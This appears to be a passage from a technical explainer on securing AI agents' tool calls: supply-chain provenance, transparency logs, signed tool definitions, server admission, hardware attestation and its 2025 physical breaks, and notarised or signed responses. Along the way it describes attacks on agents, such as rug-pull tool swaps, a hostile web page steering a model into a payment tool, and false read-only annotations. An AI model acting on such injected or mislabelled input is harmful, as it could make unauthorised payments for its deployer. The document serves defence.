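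2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the project's release process used later.
3. During the release process, the malicious code read an identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 TanStack packages. All had valid provenance that named the correct repository, workflow and build platform. A policy that allowed only the expected platform would also have accepted them. The attackers stole no npm password or publishing token, because the workflow already had permission to publish (InfoQ, 2026).

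Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, called this the first documented npm malware with valid level-three provenance. SLSA replies that the platform met only level two and a true level-three platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the standard explicitly forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses. Even a level-three provenance record wouldn't have exposed XZ's attacker, because it shows that a platform built the code faithfully, not that the code is harmless.

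Simpler evidence was available. Both automated runs that published the malicious packages ended with the status "failed", so an alarm for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes. An independent rebuild from the same source on clean machines would also have produced a package different from the published one. Either check could help a deployer that runs a tool server locally, but the project or a specialist service is better placed to run it for everyone.

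### How a transparency log proves that an entry is included

Sigstore's public log is a transparency log, and so is the database in which the Go programming language records the hash of each public package version. The operator of such a log can prove that it contains a given entry without sending the whole log. Take a log with four entries, the third of which records a release of a currency converter. H is a hash function, and h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the four entries. The log combines them in pairs:

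left = H(h₁, h₂)

right = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(left, right)

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the converter's entry is included, the operator sends just two values, h₄ and left. The deployer computes h₃ from its own copy of the entry, combines it with h₄ to get right, and combines left with right to get a root. If this matches the published root, the entry is in the log. Faking a match would require finding two different inputs with the same hash, which no known method can do for a good hash function.

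The proof stays short as the log grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover. A log with a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes.

The operator can also prove that it hasn't rewritten old entries. Suppose the log adds entries five and six. The new root is H(old root, H(h₅, h₆)), so the operator sends H(h₅, h₆), and anyone who kept the old root can hash the two together and check that the result matches the new root. If the operator had altered the first entry, h₁ would have changed, along with the left hash above it and the root of the first four entries, which would no longer match the saved root.

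A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to the haulage company. To catch this, users or independent witnesses have to compare the roots they receive. A log can prove that the malicious TanStack packages had valid signatures, but somebody still has to notice that they are malicious. With a log, developers can look for releases they didn't make, and a publisher can't quietly give one customer a different file under the same version number.

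### What a live service has to check

The software supply-chain attack most similar to an attack on a live tool hit Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, in December 2023. Many websites included a small Ledger program that fetched the latest version of a library each time it ran. Attackers published a malicious version of the library, and the websites loaded it without anyone rebuilding or reinstalling anything. The attackers stole about $600,000 within hours. A lock file would have pinned the small program but not the library it fetched.

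An agent that calls a remote tool server is in the same position as those websites. The table shows which defences can be applied.

| Defence | Tool server run locally | Tool definition | Remote server's code | Live answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored hash | Yes | Yes | No, the deployer has no copy | No, there is no earlier answer to match |
| Waiting period | Yes | Only by suspending the tool | No, the supplier decides when to update | No, an old price is useless |
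| Version numbers and expiry | Yes | Yes, if the supplier signs them | No | Yes, if the supplier signs them |
| Component list | Yes | Not applicable | Only on the supplier's word | Not applicable |
| Build provenance | Yes | Only if it comes with a release | Shows how a release was built, not whether it is running | No |
| Transparency log | Yes | Yes | Records releases, not what is running | Could show what the supplier sent, not that it was true |

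A waiting period is awkward even for a tool definition. The client can keep showing the model the old definition for a week, but a remote supplier may already have changed the code behind it, so calls in the old format could fail or do something different.

The haulage company therefore has a good reason to run a tool itself when the tool doesn't need outside data. It can install a litres-to-gallons converter from a lock file, freeze it and check it each night for known flaws. A dollars-to-euros converter needs today's exchange rate, so the company can freeze the code but still has to check the rate against a second source.

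## Attestation of tools, servers and live answers

When a tool server runs on a supplier's machines, the deployer has no copy of the code to hash and has to rely on what others say about the server. An attestation is a signed statement about who published something, what code is running or where an answer came from. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

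Whoever checks a signature also needs a reason to trust the key. The publisher of the false Postmark server could have signed it with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. A deployer would have noticed the fraud only by checking the signature against a key that came from Postmark.

### What MCP itself requires

Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers should send their name and version with every result, but the protocol doesn't verify either. Both are meant for display, logging and debugging, and programs should not base security decisions on them.

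A tool's annotations, such as hints that it only reads data or that it may destroy something, are also the operator's own claims. Under the defaults listed on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a tool with no annotations counts as one that may change or destroy data. But a hostile operator can label a payment tool as read-only, and an agent that skips approval for read-only tools would then make the payment without asking.

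TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, supports the stronger claim that a client has reached the address it asked for. A certificate authority checks who controls a web address and signs a certificate for it, which the client verifies automatically when it connects. Certificates are often free, and nearly every website has one. However, an attacker can get an equally valid certificate for a look-alike address.

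Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes logging in optional. Remote servers that require a login should use OAuth, in which an authorization server issues the client an access token. The client must name the tool server it wants the token for, and a tool server must reject tokens issued for any other server. So if the purchasing agent logs in to a hostile currency converter, the converter can't use the token it receives to place fuel orders.

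The July 2026 release tightened these rules, for example by barring a client from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the changes add no fundamentally new authorization concepts. The rules govern what a client may do at a server, but a client can't use them to find out which program the server is running.

MCP has no signatures on tool definitions either. A proposal to make every server publish a hash of each tool was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). It isn't among the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The project now plans a release every March and September, so the proposal could next be added in March 2027.

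Customers also can't reliably detect tampering by comparing their tool lists. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server offer different tools to callers with different permissions, so two customers can receive different lists without any tampering.

### Signed tool definitions

In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose that a tool's provider sign the tool's whole definition, including the description, the input and output formats, a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. It then compares the definition with the one the user approved, and asks for approval again if the version is new or the content has changed under the same version number.

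If the check passes, the client knows that the holder of the provider's key published this definition and that nobody has altered it since. A stored hash can also reveal changes, but it doesn't prove who published the definition. The check also lets the client confirm that an update came from the same provider, although the user still has to approve it.

Like a stored hash, the signature can't reveal new code behind an unchanged definition. In the paper's example of a rug pull, the operator of an approved wallpaper tool changes only the code, so that the tool also uploads financial documents. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal list of operations and formats that the service accepts. That would reveal a new operation or input, but not new behaviour behind the old ones.

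ETDI is a prototype. Its designers published demonstration code but didn't measure delays or how often users would have to approve changes again. Providers would have to protect their signing keys, and client developers would have to build the checks.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, describe a signed record with more in it:

record = Sign(hash of definition, version, time, hash of dependencies)

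The server's operator signs the record. Before each call, the client verifies the signature, compares the definition's hash with the approved one, checks that the version number hasn't decreased, and compares the dependencies with a list of known-good ones. The version check serves the same purpose as in The Update Framework. The design also stores every record in a log similar to the transparency logs used for software.

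The dependency hash is less useful when the server is remote, because the deployer can't examine the installed packages. An operator whose packages have changed could keep signing the old hash.

Acharya and Gupta estimate, from the speed of the system's parts, that these checks would add less than 2 milliseconds to a call. A typical model response takes half a second to five seconds. Nobody has built the system, so their claim that the full design covers 21 of 23 types of attack is also theoretical.

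### Admitting a server and limiting its tools

A deployer may want to know who published a server's tools and whether its own organisation has accepted the server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each server publish a small signed document at a standard web address. The document names the server and its publisher and states how sensitive the data the server handles may be. It can also list the web addresses where the document is valid.

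The signer can be any party whose key the deployer has stored in advance. The deployer's client fetches the document and checks, among other things, that the key is on its list and hasn't expired, that the key's owner may approve servers at this level of sensitivity, and that the signature is valid. The client locks the list of keys when it starts, so an attacker who takes control of the model later can't add a key.

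The deployer also keeps a list of permitted tools for each admitted server, and the client blocks calls to any other tool before sending anything. The haulage company could allow the ordering service's tools for requesting a quotation and placing an order, but not a tool for changing payment details. If a hostile web page persuaded the model to call that tool, the client would block the call.

To test the system, Metere had a small language model generate 14,378 forged documents and 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list, and the client rejected all of them. These numbers add little evidence, because a program that accepts only exact matches will reject any other name, and the model had no key to forge a signature with. Hand-designed tests were more informative because they revealed that an earlier version accepted a genuine document copied to a different server. Metere fixed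 this by adding the list of valid addresses.

Metere's company, Enclawed, ships this system in its products. But suppliers must publish a signed server document for the client to check, and public tool servers don't yet do this. In a live test with Google's Gmail server, the client had no document from Google, so it relied on Enclawed's own signed connector and the closed list of tools.

The paper doesn't report how much delay the checks add. The documents have no expiry date of their own and can't be withdrawn quickly if someone steals the signing key. The scheme also doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing its permitted tools. The closed list is the most useful part for the haulage company because it needs no cooperation from the supplier.

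### How a chip reports which program is running

A signed definition or server document says nothing about the program that will answer the next call. Remote attestation addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter what runs there. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main versions for servers. A check works as follows:

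1. As the protected program loads, the chip hashes it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The client, or a verifier acting for it, sends a new random number as a challenge.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and usually a hash of the public key that the program will use for its connection.
4. The verifier traces the signature to the chip's manufacturer, checks for the right random number and up-to-date chip software, and compares the measurement with an approved value.
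5. The client sends its request only if the server proves that it holds the key in the report.

Without the random number, a supplier could replay a report from before it replaced the program. Without the connection key, it could pass on a genuine report from one machine while answering from another.

If everything matches, a genuine chip was running a program with that hash when it answered the challenge. Someone still has to decide which hash to approve. The supplier could publish source code that outsiders can compile into an identical program, so that an auditor could read the code and compute the hash. If the supplier only announces a hash, a match would show only that the program is the one the supplier intended to run.

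The measurement also doesn't cover most of the data a program reads later. A vendor's pricing program can run the approved code and still read a false price from its database.

Companies already use remote attestation for some large services. For example, Apple devices send requests to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's cloud service for AI features, only if a server attests that it runs software listed in a public transparency log. Cloud companies also rent out protected machines, which usually run ordinary work only slightly slower than unprotected ones. But MCP's rules for tools and authorization include no standard way for a client to request attestation, so a deployer would have to arrange it with each supplier.

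### ACLE-MCP

An attestation report goes out of date if the supplier replaces the program after the client connects. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore links each important call to a recent check of the program that will carry it out.

A verifier first checks the program and signs a result that has an expiry time. A separate service then combines this result with the client's login and issues a short-lived permission for a single kind of call. The permission specifies the caller, the approved program, the tool and the allowed values. In the diesel order, it might allow one purchase of up to 30,000 litres at no more than €0.84 a litre. Just before the tool's code runs, a gate on the supplier's side checks that the permission is valid and belongs to this caller, and that the program check is recent enough.

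Ding and colleagues tested the complete system and four weaker versions on four ordinary tasks and six types of attack, such as calling the wrong tool or inserting an extra step. All five versions completed every ordinary task. The delay in the table is the 95th percentile, meaning that 95 percent of ordinary requests finished within that time.

| Version | Attacks blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|
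| Login only | 0% | 12.2 ms |
| Login, plus a program check when the client connects | 0% | 17.3 ms |
| Short-lived permission without a program check | 66.7% | 11.6 ms |
| Rules on tools, values and the order of calls | 83.3% | 11.1 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | 100% | 15.3 ms |

ACLE-MCP's 95th-percentile delay was 25.7 percent, or about 3 milliseconds, longer than the delay with a login alone. This number is imprecise because it depends on the two or three slowest of each version's 40 ordinary requests. Two versions with extra checks were faster than the login alone, which suggests random variation of about a millisecond. All the services ran locally with simulated program checks, so the result also excludes the time real hardware would need to produce a report.

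Another experiment removed one part of the system at a time. Without the program check, 30 of 190 attacks succeeded, all of them involving a replaced, compromised or mismatched program. The remaining checks, such as those on the caller and the permitted values, stopped the other 160. A deployer could run many of those checks without special hardware.

When the gate accepted only check results less than 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attack in which the program changed between the check and the call. It blocked 60 percent of them with a limit of half a second and none with a limit of five seconds. These rates depend on how quickly the simulated attackers replaced the program, but the results show why a single check at connection time isn't enough for a payment.

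The gate must be impossible to bypass, but it runs on the supplier's side. If the supplier can send requests to the tool by another route, the guarantee doesn't cover them. ACLE-MCP is therefore better at protecting an honest supplier's customers from a break-in than at restraining a dishonest supplier. It is a prototype, and its designers claim only that it is feasible.

### The physical attacks of 2025

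In three sets of experiments in 2025, researchers broke the protection of trusted hardware by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Approximate cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | $50 | Broke the protection of Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Recovered the key that an Intel SGX machine used to sign its reports |
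| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Recovered Intel signing keys, and secrets from AMD-protected machines |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the fact that these chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value. An attacker who records enough memory traffic can work out secrets from the repetitions. Battering RAM instead redirected memory addresses, which let the attacker read protected data or put old data back.

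Theft of the signing key is especially damaging for remote attestation. An attacker who has the key can run any program and sign a report with any measurement and any random number. The forged report passes the usual checks because the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside what these products are designed to prevent, and they didn't plan fixes. They advise customers to use machines in physically secure places. This is reasonable for a company worried about hackers or other customers of the same cloud service, but it helps much less when the deployer distrusts the machine's owner.

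Suppose the ordering service promises to run an audited program that ranks dealers only by price. Earlier, favouring one dealer earned the service an extra €360 per order, so about three orders from this one customer would pay for the equipment for a WireTap attack, though the service would also need someone with the skill to use it. The attestation is more convincing if the program runs in a large cloud company's data centre, where the ordering service's staff can't open the machine. An ordinary attestation report doesn't prove where the machine is, so the deployer would have to confirm its location another way.

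### Why an encrypted connection leaves no proof

The purchasing agent receives a diesel price of €0.90 over TLS, and the vendor later insists that it sent €0.80. TLS gave the agent good evidence that the price came from the vendor, but the agent can't prove this to anyone else.

At the start of a TLS connection, the server signs the setup messages, which shows that it holds the private key that matches its certificate. That signature doesn't cover data sent later, such as a price. The two sides also compute the same secret session keys, and the server uses one to attach a short code to each piece of data it sends. Only someone with that session key can produce a valid code.

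The agent knows that it didn't write the price itself, so the vendor must have. An auditor can't rule out that the haulage company, which owns the agent, wrote it, because the company holds the same key as the vendor and could have produced a valid authentication code for any price. A saved recording of the whole connection has the same weakness.

### TLSNotary and DECO

TLSNotary solves this by splitting the client's session keys between the agent and a third party, the notary. The two use cryptography to encrypt requests and check replies together without either holding a complete key. The vendor's server handles the session as an ordinary connection and needs no changes.

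The agent commits to its record of the encrypted reply before it has the full key, so it can't forge a different reply. The notary signs this record without seeing the price. Later, the agent can show an auditor the line with the price and hide the rest, including the company's account number.

If the check passes, the auditor knows that the server at the vendor's address sent that price during the session, provided the agent and the notary didn't conspire. Together they hold the whole key and could invent a reply, so the haulage company can't act as its own notary. Oraclize, an early oracle service, used an older version of TLSNotary, so the idea has been in practical use for about a decade.

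Splitting the keys requires the client to upload a lot of data. According to a 2025 estimate in the project's documentation, its improved version would require about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte the client sends and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte it receives. For a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte price, the client would upload about 35 megabytes, more than 10,000 times the size of the messages. This would take about 28 seconds at 10 megabits a second, and 3 seconds at 100. That would be acceptable for a weekly order but wasteful for a price the agent reads every minute. The software was free to use in 2025, though its developers still labelled it an early test version.

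DECO, which Fan Zhang and colleagues at Cornell published in 2020, also splits the keys with a third party. It mainly adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing it. For example, the haulage company could prove that the vendor's price was above €0.85 without showing the price.

In the researchers' tests of DECO over a long-distance connection, setup took about 3 seconds and sending a query took about 2.5, excluding work the parties could do in advance. The proofs took another 3 to 13 seconds, depending on the task. Chainlink, which runs blockchain oracles, acquired DECO in 2020, but customers of most websites have no ready-made service to notarise their connections.

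### When the supplier signs its answer

The vendor can instead sign the price, which takes far less data and time. RFC 9421, an internet standard from February 2024, defines how to sign chosen parts of a web request or response. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long. With its accompanying details, it adds a few hundred bytes and well under a millisecond. Anyone who knows the vendor's public key can check a saved response years later, without a notary.

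The vendor should sign a hash of the response's content as well as the time and the address. Otherwise, someone can change the price and the signature will still pass. The vendor should also sign the details of the request, or the agent could receive a genuine price for Rotterdam in reply to a question about Antwerp.

RFC 9421 is already used, mostly to sign requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its requests so that websites can distinguish it from imitators. Signed responses are rarer, and MCP doesn't require them. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every MCP message and every tool definition. It is a single-author draft that expires in February 2027 and has no official standing.

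C2PA, a standard from a group of technology and media companies, signs files instead of replies. A camera, editing program or publisher attaches a signed record of how the file was made, along with a hash of the file. The record can stay with the file when it moves from one website to another, whereas an RFC 9421 signature belongs to a particular web message. The record is usually kilobytes in size, or larger if it includes preview images.

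Several makers of cameras, phones and image generators already support C2PA. For the haulage company, C2PA would suit a photograph of a fuel delivery or a scanned invoice better than a price feed. Many websites remove the C2PA record from uploaded files, so a missing record isn't evidence of forgery.

A C2PA record with a genuine signature can also be wrong about where an image came from. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got a Nikon Z6III to sign an image that a different camera had taken.

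| Method | Who vouches for the answer | Must the supplier take part? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TLS | Nobody that an outsider could check | No | None |
| TLSNotary | The notary | No | About 35 MB of uploads for one price |
| DECO | The third party in the connection | No | About 5.5 seconds, plus 3 to 13 for proofs |
| RFC 9421 | The supplier | Yes | A few hundred bytes |
| C2PA | The maker of the file or device | Yes | Usually some kilobytes |

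### The diesel price with every check in place

Suppose the haulage company uses all these methods, and the data vendor's employee again enters €0.90 in the database instead of €0.80.

The price tool's definition has a valid signature and hasn't changed since approval. The server's signed document names the right vendor, and the tool is on the company's closed list. A genuine chip, replying to a challenge sent a moment before, reports that the server is running the audited program. The program reads €0.90 from the database, the vendor signs the response, and a notary confirms that it came from the vendor's server. Every check passes, but the price is false and lets the agent overpay by €2,700.

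Other causes of the same false price give different results.

| Why the agent or its log has €0.90 | Signed definition | Server admission | Program attestation | Signed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A look-alike server sent it | Detects it if the look-alike must use the vendor's key | Detects it if the document lists valid addresses | Not by itself, since the look-alike may run the same program | Detects it |
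| An intruder replaced the vendor's pricing program | No | No | Detects it | No, the vendor's key still signs |
| Someone changed the price in the company's log afterwards | No | No | No | Detects it |
| The vendor's employee mistyped it | No | No | No | No |

The entries assume that the client has the vendor's genuine public key, that nobody has stolen the matching private key, and that nobody has physically attacked the chip. To detect the employee's mistake, the company needs a second price source, which could be an unsigned web page.

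### Knowing who could have lied

Attestation is still useful because it narrows the possible causes of a false answer. Without it, a wrong price might come from a look-alike server, an intruder, the vendor's program, the vendor's data or an edited log. If all the checks in the example pass, the error is most likely in the vendor's data or the audited program. The company then knows whom to ask, and the vendor can't plausibly claim that the agent made up the number.

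Signed answers can also make dishonesty less profitable. In the earlier example of a supplier with a $400,000 contract, skewing answers became unprofitable once the monthly chance of detection exceeded 2.5 percent. Suppose the deployer has a 4 percent chance of noticing a false answer each month, but half the time the supplier can escape blame by denying that it sent the answer. The effective chance is then 2 percent, and skewing is profitable. If answers are signed, the supplier can't credibly deny sending them, so the chance returns to 4 percent and skewing becomes unprofitable. The deployer still has to show that the answer was false, which was the difficulty in the Libor cases.

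Signed answers also help customers catch a vendor that targets only one of them, which test queries from another account can't do. If the vendor signs a price of €0.90 for the haulage company and €0.80 for another customer, for the same fuel, place and minute, the two signed messages prove that it gave different answers. The customers could compare the messages directly or put them in a transparency log.

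This works only for a price that should be the same for everyone. A dealer may legitimately offer a large customer a discount, so two signed quotations with different prices don't prove that the dealer did anything wrong. The company would therefore do best to start by asking its market data vendor for signed responses, and to keep every response it uses for an order.
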